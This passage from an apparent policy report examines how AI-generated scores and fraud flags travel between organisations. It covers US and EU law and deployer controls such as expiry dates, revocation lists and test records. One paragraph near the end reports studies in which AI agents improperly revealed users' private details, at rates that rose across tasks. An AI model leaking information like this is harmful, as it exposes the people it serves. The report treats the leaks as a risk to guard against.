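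The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes that the statute did not change, so plaintiffs can still make the same argument without the regulator's support. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). An opinion article, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), argues that legislators rather than courts should decide whether to extend developers' responsibility. That would be a good objection if the plaintiffs wanted a new duty, but they claim that the existing definition already covers the score.

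Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green reviewed the litigation around September in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). At this stage a court normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so refusing to dismiss the case would not establish that Eightfold collected the data.

A victory for the plaintiffs would give applicants a chance to see and dispute a report before an employer rejected them. They might still not learn everything they want to know, because the Act's rule on access to files does not require an agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors". However, the employer must separately supply a copy of any report it intends to act on. Correcting a wrong job title could change an applicant's score, but an applicant whom the model underrates despite correct details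 would have little to dispute.

### Vendors and discrimination law

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination, whatever the source of its data. Workday supplies human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools.

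Part of the case relies on *disparate impact*, which means a practice disadvantages a protected group and the defendant can't adequately justify it, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal ban on age-related disparate impact doesn't protect job applicants.

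In June 2026 she let most of the remaining claims proceed, including some under California law for jobs outside the state. She accepted that Workday's alleged design and operation of the tools in California connected those claims closely enough to the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). One plaintiff alleges that the tools penalise employment gaps that reflect medical leave. If so, the software would add to the lasting harm caused by an earlier setback.

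No court has found that Workday discriminated. Unlike the Eightfold theory, a ruling for the plaintiffs would cover software that disadvantages older applicants even when it uses only the employer's own data. But discrimination law would not help an applicant whom the software confused with a stranger, unless such errors fell more heavily on a protected group. Consumer reporting law is better suited to that mistake.

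The two kinds of case also need different evidence. To show disparate impact, plaintiffs need results for many applicants, which Workday holds. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that legal privilege may protect some bias tests that Workday's lawyers commissioned, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed. Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to prove anything about other applicants' scores to argue that Eightfold omitted the required procedures.

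### Sources: furnishers and General Motors

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an organisation that supplies information to a consumer reporting agency is a *furnisher*. A furnisher must not report information it knows to be inaccurate, must correct errors it discovers, and must investigate disputes that the consumer reporting agency passes on. Individuals can sue a furnisher only for failing to investigate a dispute properly, while regulators enforce the other duties. If a welfare agency wrongly reported a claimant, the claimant would therefore have to dispute the entry through the consumer reporting agency before suing the welfare agency under the Act.

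Public bodies can be furnishers too. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a borrower could sue a federal lender that had allegedly told TransUnion his repaid loans were overdue. The Court found that Congress had removed the federal government's usual immunity from such claims.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a source under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. Its order against General Motors, finalised in January 2026, bars the carmaker for five years from giving consumer reporting agencies data on drivers' locations or behaviour.

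The FTC alleged that General Motors recorded drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds, as well as hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. Many drivers had signed up for the Smart Driver feature without understanding how their data would be used. Consumer reporting agencies used the data in reports for insurers, some of which then refused cover or charged more. The 20-year order includes the five-year ban and generally requires General Motors to obtain express consent before collecting or sharing such data.

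The FTC's order against General Motors shows that a regulator can stop a company from sharing the data it collects without proving that any record was false. Driving data may even predict insurance claims quite well. The FTC alleged that General Motors collected and sold the data without informed consent, so the order is less useful against a company that gets informed consent and then shares an unreliable score. General Motors settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory.

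### Recipients in the United States

American employers, landlords and lenders that use consumer reports have mainly procedural duties, and don't have to check that a report is true or that a score suits the decision. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get their permission. It must also certify to the agency that it will follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act's rules and won't use the report to discriminate unlawfully. A landlord or lender that refuses someone must tell them which agency supplied the report.

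Several states have added requirements to disclose the use of AI. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Colorado repealed a broader law before it took effect. According to Epstein Becker Green, the replacement applies from January 2027 and requires notice and disclosure instead of risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

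Such laws are less likely to help once a classification has passed through other organizations. An employer who reads "previous benefit irregularity" in an ordinary background report may not know that a model was involved, and may not count as using AI under these laws.

### Europe: when producing a score is itself a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in general, so a claimant doesn't have to show that a score is a consumer report. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

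In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the defence that credit-scoring companies only calculate a number and the bank makes the decision. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and the general method, but withheld details of the calculation, citing trade secrecy.

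The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score also significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The court therefore concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

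The judges also wanted to close a gap, because if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The ruling places the duty to explain on SCHUFA instead. Hopkins and colleagues studied the same problem of missing information in chains of AI suppliers.

Under the ruling, the source's duty depends on what the recipient does with the score. SCHUFA might sell the same score to two banks, one that refuses everyone below a cut-off and one that only asks low scorers for payslips. Only the first bank clearly draws strongly on the score. A bureau can therefore be making a restricted decision because of how a customer uses its score, so it has a good reason to find out how customers use it. The ruling also fits a transmitted score better than the caseworker's note in the welfare example, because a human wrote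 the note after deciding to suspend payments.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided what people can ask a credit-scoring company to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough (C-203/22). The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. The company did not have to hand over a complex formula, which would not have helped her much. It might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

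If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The customer learns only why the model produced the score, even from a good explanation. To get the score changed, she would still have to show that it was wrong or unlawful.

### New purposes and corrections under the GDPR

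The GDPR also applies when a human makes the final decision. An organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must normally show that this is compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a law authorises the use. The regulation lists five considerations:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- the nature of the data
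- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

On these criteria, the welfare agency would struggle to justify sharing its fraud flag with a landlord. The purposes have little in common, claimants must provide the data to receive support, and a refusal by the landlord could leave them homeless. Sending the flag to another office that investigates the same kind of fraud would be easier to defend. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate.

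Article 19 requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data describes asks, the organisation must also name those recipients. If the European welfare agency erased its flag, it would have to tell the screening company. If the screening company then erased its own entry, it would have to tell the landlord. An American court that expunges a case, by contrast, might not tell the companies holding copies.

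This works only if each organisation in the chain has recorded where it sent the data and accepts that the data was wrong. The agency might insist that 0.83 accurately recorded the model's output, even though the claimant had committed no fraud. The duty also doesn't require the landlord to reconsider an earlier refusal.

Unless a GDPR exception applies, a European organisation that receives personal data from someone other than the person concerned must tell that person within a month that it has the data and where the data came from. A claimant could then learn of the flag before being refused anything. Someone who suffers damage can seek compensation from any organisation responsible for it. When several organisations are responsible for the same processing, each is liable to the person for the whole amount and can recover a share from the others.

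### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. One of its few outright bans, which has applied since February 2025, is on *social scoring*. It covers AI systems that evaluate people or groups over a period of time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a system is banned if the resulting score leads to harmful treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour, or that occurs in social contexts "unrelated" to those in which the data originated.

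The rule on unrelated contexts comes closer than any other provision to banning downstream reuse itself. The rule would probably apply if a city combined library fines, missed medical appointments and parking offences into a reliability score, and a housing office used that score to turn people away. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a fraud model flags a single benefit claim once and a landlord later learns about it. A court might find that the model never evaluated the claimant's social behaviour over time, or that the agency did not use the model to produce a social score.

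The Act also places duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. A provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and a deployer must follow them. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud flag may fall outside these duties even though it can lead the bank to close someone's account.

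A deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's much heavier duties. This happens if the change makes the system high-risk, as when a company uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants. It can also happen if a substantial modification gives a high-risk system a purpose that its original assessment did not cover.

These rules apply to the AI system, but institutions that reuse a classification often receive only the system's output. A landlord who reads three words in a screening report does not operate the fraud model, receives no instructions for it and has not changed its purpose. The rule on becoming a provider would matter much more if the landlord obtained the model and ran it on applicants.

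The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package, with duties for uses such as hiring and credit starting on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Deployers should therefore check the current timetable before treating the duties as binding in December 2026. The proposal kept the ban on social scoring in unrelated contexts, and the GDPR applies regardless of the timetable.

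### Uses that fall between the rules

Public agencies can often share classifications with each other without triggering the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on consumer reports. An agency that passes a flag to another for free may not count as a consumer reporting agency under the Act. When police act on a face recognition match, they are deciding whether to arrest someone, not whether that person is eligible for credit or a job. Angela Lipps could not use the Act's dispute process to correct the match that led to her arrest.

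Other American laws fill part of this gap. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies disclose records about people, but allows disclosures for "routine uses" that an agency has announced and that are compatible with the original purpose. A 1988 amendment covers many computer comparisons of records for federal benefit programmes. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of such a comparison, it must verify the information independently and give the person notice and time to respond. This protection is stronger than what many private recipients must provide, but it doesn't cover every score that a state or city agency shares.

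European governments can pass laws that authorise sharing, but courts may still review them. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch welfare fraud system, because it was too opaque to justify the interference with people's private lives. The GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients about corrections to data, but its definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under the law. An organisation that corrects a flag may therefore not have to tell an investigator who already has it.

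The law leaves a bigger gap for in-house reuse in the United States than in Europe. A bank that uses its own fraud flag to reject an employee's application for promotion has not obtained a report from a third party. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) notes that even the CFPB's circular recognised the exclusion for first-hand transactions and experiences. Companies under common ownership can also share such information freely. The GDPR would still require the bank to justify the new purpose.

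Some decisions don't fit the American list of purposes well. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) describes a lawsuit in which customers alleged that twelve retailers had shared their data with a software company, The Retail Equation. The company allegedly used purchase histories and social media to score how likely a customer's returns were to be fraudulent. A shop that refuses a return is not deciding on credit, insurance or a job, so the customers had to argue that the refusal fell under a less clearly defined part of the Act.

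Some AI outputs don't describe a named person. For example, patrol software may label a street high-risk, and police may then stop people who walk there. Because the label describes the street, it may not be personal data under European law until someone links it to an individual. The AI Act's ban on social scoring mentions groups, but a prediction about a place is not necessarily an evaluation of the people in it.

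### Whether liability discourages useful sharing

Making sources liable for later uses could stop them from sharing warnings that do more good than harm. Suppose a bank sends another bank 100 fraud flags, and 77 of them are correct. Each correct flag saves the second bank $1,000, and each wrong one costs a customer $500. The flags save the second bank $77,000 and cost customers $11,500. But if the first bank has to pay the $11,500 and receives nothing for the correct flags, it will stop sending them.

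The second bank could solve this by paying for the flags. At $200 each, the 100 flags would bring the first bank $20,000, enough to compensate the customers. If only 14 of them were right, the flags would save the second bank $14,000 but cost customers $43,000. No price would then suit both banks, so liability would rightly stop the transfer.

Real sources can't calculate their liability so precisely. Lawsuits are expensive, juries can make mistakes, and an online service can hardly charge the police for warning them about a possible attack. A cautious company might therefore report no one, even someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

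Legislators can protect institutions that share useful warnings without protecting every later use of those warnings. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks that register with the Treasury share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing without being liable for doing so. They must keep the information secure and may use it only for a few related purposes, such as deciding whether to keep an account open. A bank that used a warning to reject a job applicant would not have that protection.

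Limiting the right to sue furnishers is another compromise. It protects organisations that share information in good faith and correct it when asked. But the person has to find the error first, and a bank that shares a suspicion of money laundering may not be allowed to tell the customer.

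## What a deployer can do to limit reuse

The law leaves a deployer many choices about whether to create a label, who may see it and what happens to copies. The deployer has less control over a label once it leaves the deployer's systems. A welfare agency can program its database to reject a landlord's query about a fraud flag. Once the landlord has a copy of the flag, the agency can only ask the landlord to delete it, unless a contract or a law requires the landlord to do so.

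### Labels that never exist

A deployer can limit reuse most reliably by not creating a label. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps the staff who take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether to send an investigator. Its first version gave each child scores from 1 to 20, including one for the risk that a court would place the child in care within two years.

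According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county's tool produces no score if the county holds only basic details, such as age and address, on the people involved. This applied to about 10% of calls in April 2017.

A welfare agency could have its model produce tasks instead of labels. The caseworker would see "ask for March payslips" and no fraud score. If that note later reached a landlord, it would reveal much less than "fraud risk: high".

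A deployer can also delete a result as soon as it has served its purpose. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, and its policy is to immediately delete the facial data of anyone who doesn't match.

If an agency deletes its scores, nobody can check later whether the model wrongly flagged one group more than another, and claimants can't examine the scores they want to challenge. Allegheny County keeps its scores for quality checks and evaluation. An agency that keeps old scores can reduce the risk of reuse by storing them in a research file that uses codes instead of names and that caseworkers can't open.

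### Answering only the question asked

A recipient often needs only the answer to one question, not the data behind it. The Netherlands handles criminal records this way. An employer asks the applicant for a certificate of conduct (VOG in Dutch). The applicant requests it from Justis, a government screening authority, which examines their record and decides whether anything in it matters for that job. Justis gives the example of an offence that would be a problem for a teacher but may be irrelevant for an accountant.

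If Justis issues the certificate, the employer learns only that the applicant is suitable. If Justis refuses, it informs only the applicant, according to the Municipality of Voorschoten's *Certificate of good conduct*. The applicant may still obtain a certificate for a different job.

The system can withhold the record because the government controls the only official copy. Employers can't consult the database, as van ’t Zand-Kurtovic and Boone explain in *Privacy, promotionalism and the proliferation of state-performed criminal record screening* (2023). People can't freely obtain a copy of their own record either, so an employer can't pressure them into handing one over. An American court that has already sold its files in bulk could not introduce such a system so easily.

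Justis may search very broadly to produce the narrow answer that an employer receives. It normally looks back four years, but it looks back further for some offences and jobs, and without any limit for sexual offences. It can consider pending and dismissed cases and, for some posts that demand high integrity, police information that never led to charges.

Justis receives more than 1.4 million certificate requests a year and refuses about 3,000, or 0.2%. This low refusal rate understates the effect on people with records. When an applicant can't produce a certificate, an employer can infer that there is probably something on file. Van ’t Zand-Kurtovic and Boone report that many people with records avoid jobs that require a certificate, or disappear after being refused one because they are ashamed.

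Protecting privacy may also have encouraged more screening. Requests for certificates have increased eightfold since 2004, and employers now screen about one in seven job applicants. In a survey of 875 employers, 78% said they asked for certificates because they felt obliged to. Interviews showed that most didn't know whether the law or their own company's policy required it. About 40% of employers saw the certificate as a mere administrative burden.

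The government also earns money from the requests. In 2016 it raised the fee from €24.55 to €33.85, which brought in an extra €6.2 million. About four-fifths of the increase paid for the authority's other screening work. Nobody has established whether the certificates prevent crime.

A deployer that copies the Dutch design should therefore limit which questions recipients may ask. Suppose a city's housing benefit office may ask the welfare agency only whether to check a claimant's income before paying. If the agency answers "yes" only for people with a fraud flag, the housing office will soon learn what "yes" means. The agency can prevent this by adding random checks. If 2% of claimants have a flag and the agency also answers "yes" for another 8% chosen at random, only one in five people with a "yes" has a flag. Some people without a flag will then have to provide payslips, but the agency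 can also use the random checks to find out how often the model misses fraud.

### Restricting who sees a score

In Allegheny County, only call screeners and their supervisors see a family's score. The 2019 document states that investigators and the courts have no access to the score. The Associated Press (2017) reported that county officials wanted to avoid biasing the investigators who visit a family's home.

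The restriction also protects the evidence about the model. Because the model predicts whether a child will go into care, investigators who saw a high score might push harder for removal, and the score would help cause the outcome it predicted. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that after the tool was introduced, a larger share of the children whom screeners sent for investigation needed further help. The staff who decided whether to open those cases had not seen the scores, so their decisions were a reasonably independent check.

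The evidence that staff obey the rule comes mainly from the county itself. An older version of Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page says the score "is not shared beyond call screening". A later county report, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), also says that no investigator or caseworker ever sees it. The newer version of the web page doesn't mention who may see the score. This omission doesn't mean the rule has changed, but the county was considering changing it in 2019.

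A lawsuit has raised doubts about the rule. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss a claim by a disabled couple whose child the county took away. Their lawyers allege that a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If this unproven allegation is true, either the score reached someone who should not have seen it, or the caseworker guessed. An independent review of the access logs would be better evidence than the county's assurance or the lawyers' account, although it would not show whether a colleague had mentioned the score aloud.

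Even if a deployer hides the score from investigators, they might infer a high one from a screener's decision to send the family for investigation. The inference would be weak, at least with the first version of the tool, because screeners sent 61% of the highest-risk referrals for investigation but also 31% of the low-risk ones. If screeners had always followed the score, an investigator could have worked out the label just from being assigned the case.

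### Declared purposes and contracts

Before releasing data, a deployer can require the recipient to state how they will use it. The Merced County Superior Court in California does this with its *Bulk Data Request to Access Court Disposition Records Request Form*. A buyer who pays $600 a year for court outcomes must answer "What is this information going to be used for?" and affirm that the answers are true.

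A signed statement helps to prove later that a buyer lied, but it doesn't stop the buyer from lying. In 2006 the data broker ChoicePoint agreed to pay $15 million after the FTC alleged that it had sold the personal records of more than 163,000 people to identity thieves who posed as legitimate businesses. A deployer therefore has to check who the recipient is and whether its queries match its stated purpose. For example, a landlord with ten flats who makes 4,000 queries a month is probably passing the results to somebody else.

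A contract can also ban resale and require recipients to keep their copies up to date. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *SCAO Bulk Data Verification and Indemnification Agreement* (2025) requires regular subscribers to download and install new court data every week. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't bind a second company that buys a case record from a subscriber. One solution is to require each buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers, as NCLC recommends for deleted court records.

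AI companies' usage policies work in much the same way. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Anthropic requires human review and disclosure for some similar uses. Either company can close the account of a customer that breaks its rules. But if a screening firm uses a model to label tenants and sells the labels to landlords, the landlords haven't agreed to those rules. The AI company also can't tell from the model's output where the labels went.

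The threat of losing access to data may be the best way to enforce a contract. The law professor Chien (2025) argues in *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* that background-check companies treat lawsuits as a cost of doing business but can't easily produce reports without data. NCLC wants courts to audit bulk buyers regularly and cut off those that fail.

This works only if the deployer is the sole source. Court News Ohio notes that many screening companies buy from intermediaries or scrape websites, so they may never sign a court's contract. In 2009 Oklahoma's highest court went further and banned bulk distribution of electronic case information in its order *In the Matter of Public Access to Electronic Case Information*. The order still let anyone look up individual cases online, so a company with suitable software could try to rebuild the bulk file one page at a time. A welfare agency is in a stronger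 position because it doesn't publish its fraud flags.

### Labels and notices that travel with the data

When a deployer releases a classification, it can attach the facts a recipient needs to judge it: the date, the model version, the intended use and how often similar results were right. Chien notes that Virginia requires something similar for criminal records. Companies must show the date on which they collected the data, so a landlord can at least see that an entry is three years old.

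A recipient can still ignore the information, as police have ignored warnings that a face recognition match is only a lead. The information can also get lost when someone copies only the main result. A deployer can make this less likely by including the uncertainty in the label. "Unverified: fraud found in 3 of 10 similar claims" is harder to misread than "fraud flag: yes" with the error rate in a separate document.

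A redisclosure notice tells recipients that they may not pass the data on. The best-known American example comes from Part 2, a federal regulation on addiction treatment records. When a treatment programme shares a patient's record with the patient's consent, it must include a notice that federal law prohibits unauthorised use or disclosure.

The notice has legal force because the regulation binds recipients as well as the clinic. A 2024 revision relaxed the rule for records whose use the patient has consented to for treatment, payment and health care operations. Hospitals and insurers that receive such a record can now generally share it under the ordinary health privacy rules, but they still may not use it against the patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a special court order.

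Because the older rule was so strict and many electronic systems couldn't separate addiction records from the rest of a patient's file, some networks that hospitals use to exchange records left addiction records out entirely. A doctor could then prescribe an opioid without knowing about the patient's addiction. A similar notice on a company's AI outputs would be weaker, because usually only the company's contracts, and no comparable law, would require recipients to obey it.

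### Expiry dates and lists of recipients

An expiry date removes a label without anyone having to prove it wrong. The date should be early, since the seven-year limit on American background checks did not measurably help people find ordinary jobs. The deployer can delete expired labels from its own database, but copies held elsewhere remain until their holders delete them.

Allegheny County's tool shows how an expiry date can affect a model. Pennsylvania deletes unfounded reports of child abuse or neglect after one year and 120 days. It generally keeps founded ones for at least five years and 120 days. The tool reads the current database whenever it calculates a score, so a deleted report can't affect later scores. But the county keeps old scores for evaluation, and some will reflect deleted reports.

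To correct copies of a classification, a deployer has to know who has them. It can log the recipient, date, purpose and exact data of each release. The US Privacy Act requires federal agencies to keep such a log for many disclosures and to tell the listed recipients about later corrections. The log doesn't show where the data goes after the first recipient unless that recipient keeps one too. It can also be sensitive, because an entry showing that the police asked about someone may make that person look suspicious to later readers.

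### Pennsylvania's LifeCycle file

Pennsylvania's courts have a revocation feed, which is a regular list of the entries that everyone holding copies must delete or correct. They call it the LifeCycle file. Community Legal Services (2019), a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia, describes how it fits into the state's automatic sealing of criminal records:

1. The courts send the State Police a list of cases that appear to qualify for sealing.
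2. The State Police compare the list with their own data and report any case that doesn't match or qualify.
3. County courts order the sealing of the remaining cases.
4. The state's courts remove those cases from public view and add them to the LifeCycle file.
5. Companies that subscribe to the courts' bulk data use the file to delete their own copies.

The subscribers' contract makes the last step compulsory. According to Chien, subscribers must retrieve the data every week and make anyone who received an expunged case from them delete it too. A subscriber that deletes expunged cases as soon as it retrieves the data will hold them for three or four days on average after the courts list them, compared with about six months for a company that copies the records once a year. The Indiana courts say that one of their two delivery methods passes on changes about every 15 minutes.

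The LifeCycle file also makes it hard for subscribers to claim they didn't know a case had been expunged, because they have received the case number in a deletion list. Community Legal Services explains that screening companies accept that they should not report expunged cases, but sometimes use this defence. Sharon Dietrich, the lawyer who warns clients that expunged cases may reappear, calls the list "an elegantly simple solution" that "usually works".

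Dietrich bases this on experience and gives no success rate. Chien comes closest to measuring one, using background checks that one company ran, mostly for gig work, in 2017 and early 2018 and again in the first half of 2021. In Pennsylvania, charges that the law now seals automatically made up 7.2% of the charges on the earlier reports and 2.1% of those on the later ones. If the two groups of applicants were similar, about 70% of the charges that should have disappeared did.

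This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the file's effect. The company may have run a new search of the courts' website for each report, in which case sealed cases would have been missing even without a deletion list. The remaining 2.1% doesn't measure the file's failures either, because some of those charges may never have been on it.

Chien's team rechecked 400 court records that other researchers had found publicly visible although the law required them to be sealed. In the summer of 2024, 48% were still public. The sample included only known failures, so 48% isn't the error rate for the whole system. But a company can't delete a case that the courts haven't listed. Inconsistent data may explain some of the gaps, since clerks in several states recorded outcomes in many different ways, including misspellings such as "dismisse".

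A deletion list also creates a privacy risk, because it identifies the cases that the courts want people to forget. A dishonest subscriber could keep the list and sell it. The source can reduce this risk by sending only case numbers, which mean little to anyone who doesn't already have the case record. A deployer that logs who received each entry can do better by notifying only those recipients.

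Companies that never subscribed won't get the file. Allegheny County's guide to expungement warns residents that third parties may already have a record and that it "cannot be deleted or expunged" from their files. Connecticut law addresses part of this problem. Chien describes a rule that requires anyone who buys criminal records from the state to get updates, normally every month, and to permanently delete erased cases before disclosing anything.

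### Audits with test records

A recipient may say that it has deleted an entry when it hasn't. A deployer can check by planting test records. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long done this by adding invented names with addresses they control. If a customer uses the list more often than it paid for, the extra letters arrive at those addresses.

The welfare agency could give each recipient a few flags on fictitious claimants, using different claimants for each recipient. It would later mark those flags as overturned and query the recipient's system to see whether they had been removed. If a fictitious claimant given only to one contractor appeared in another company's report, the agency would know the leak began with that contractor.

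If a recipient fails to delete a random 5% of entries, ten test records have a 40% chance of revealing the failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the agency would need 59 for a 95% chance. It would also have to make sure that no test record resembled a real person and that none entered its fraud statistics.

Test records can't show whether staff have copied a flag into a letter or told a colleague about it. An audit could also ask volunteers whose flags the agency has overturned to request their own files from the recipients. Lageson and Stewart did something similar when they compared background checks on 101 people with the official records.

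### What software can enforce

Computer scientists have tried to make restrictions travel with data. In the early 2000s, researchers at Hewlett-Packard developed *sticky policies*. The sender encrypts the data and attaches a machine-readable list of conditions, such as "for income checks only; delete after 90 days". To get the decryption key, the recipient's system must accept the conditions and prove its identity to a trusted third party, which records the request.

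The software can enforce every step up to the release of the key. After that, the recipient can read, and therefore copy, the data. The record of the request then serves as evidence of who agreed to what.

A second method is a signed digital credential with a status list. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published final standards for both in May 2025. Suppose the agency issues a signed statement about a claim and gives it position 4,127 on a list. The list is a string of at least 131,072 zeros and ones. If the agency withdraws the statement, it changes the digit at position 4,127 from 0 to 1. A recipient downloads the whole list and looks up the position, so the agency can't tell which claimant the recipient is checking.

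The signature shows whether anyone has altered the statement, and the list shows whether it is still valid, but neither forces the recipient to check. Websites have used a similar system of certificates for decades, and browsers have often skipped checking whether a certificate is still valid. In 2015 Liu and colleagues found that 8% of the website certificates they studied had been revoked by their issuers, and that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation.

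A deployer can limit reuse by not handing out copies of its classifications. If recipients have to query its database each time, they get the current classification, and the deployer can refuse a query. The FBI's index of criminal records works partly like this. But a recipient can still record the answer and reuse it later.

AI agents that send messages and share files on someone's behalf need a way to judge whether a disclosure fits its context. Researchers have tried to teach them Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), a team mainly from Microsoft had agents identify the sender, subject, recipient and type of information before writing a message, and decide whether each flow was appropriate. This reduced the share of test cases with a leak from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

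Those results are an improvement, but improper disclosures in one case out of 13 would be unacceptable from a human caseworker. Errors can also accumulate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested models that remember details about a user from one task to the next. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. The share rose to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times.

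Newer models may do better, but a deployer still should not rely on an agent's judgement where an ordinary access rule would be enough. An agent that schedules appointments for the welfare agency doesn't need to read fraud flags, and it can't leak flags it never receives. Judgement is more useful when the agent needs information for one part of its work but should leave it out of another.

### A benefits agency's fraud flag

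The welfare agency's model gives a claim a score of 0.83 on 1 March, just above the threshold of 0.80. An agency that wanted to limit reuse might store these fields:

- a random flag number, with the claimant's name in a separate table
- the score, the model version and the threshold on that day
- the record of similar results, which is that investigators found fraud in 30% of claims scoring between 0.80 and 0.85
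- the intended use, "ask for payslips before the next payment"
- the status, which is "unverified" until a caseworker changes it to "confirmed" or "overturned"
- the expiry date, 30 May
- a log of every query and answer

A welfare agency that uses AI to flag claims can limit what each recipient sees. Caseworkers who review claims can open the whole entry. Investigators receive the discrepancy to look into, such as a difference between two income figures, but not the score. The housing benefit office may ask only whether to check a claimant's income. If the claimant moves to another state, the welfare agency there may receive a signed copy under a contract. Evaluators use a file without names. Everyone else, including landlords and the agency's own personnel department, gets the same refusal whether or not the claimant has been flagged.

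The flag expires after 90 days unless a caseworker has confirmed the fraud. Running the model again on the same facts does not extend the expiry date. Otherwise, monthly runs could keep renewing an unconfirmed flag for years.

By 10 April, three recipients have seen the flag. The housing office asked its question and received a "yes". The claimant is planning to move, so the next state's agency has a signed copy. A caseworker also emailed the flag to a contractor that verifies incomes. The claimant then produces payslips showing that an employer reported another worker's wages under her number, and the caseworker marks the flag as overturned.

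| Recipient | What the agency can enforce | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit office | Later answers no longer take the flag into account | Payment of any benefit the office held back after the "yes" |
| Next state's agency | The status list shows that the signed copy is invalid | A check of that list whenever staff open the file |
| Income-checking contractor | The contractor gets no new cases if it breaks its contract | Deletion of the email and of any notes based on it |

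On the same day, the agency releases any payment it has held back and sends the three recipients a notice with the flag number and the reason for the correction. It asks each of them to delete the flag, reconsider any decision based on it, name anyone else they told, and reply within ten days. The agency also sends the claimant a signed letter stating that the flag was wrong and listing the recipients. If an old copy of the flag turns up later, she can use the letter much as people use a certified copy of an expungement order.

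Even a careful process may miss something. Suppose each of three recipients has a 90% chance of acting fully on the notice. The chance that all three do is 73% (0.9³). If each has also told two equally reliable others, the chance that all nine comply is 39% (0.9⁹).

In this example, the agency could have avoided the recall by asking for the payslips before it told anyone about the flag. A rule against sharing unverified flags outside the agency would probably protect claimants better than any of the later controls. The random checks could continue, since they don't require the housing office to learn anything about fraud.

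### Pressures on the controls

A court order can override a deployer's own rules. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some users had asked it to delete. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. A welfare agency that receives a demand for its fraud flags can ask the judge to narrow the demand or restrict how the other side uses the flags. The agency can't hand over flags it never created, but it may break the law if it deletes existing ones to keep them out of a lawsuit.

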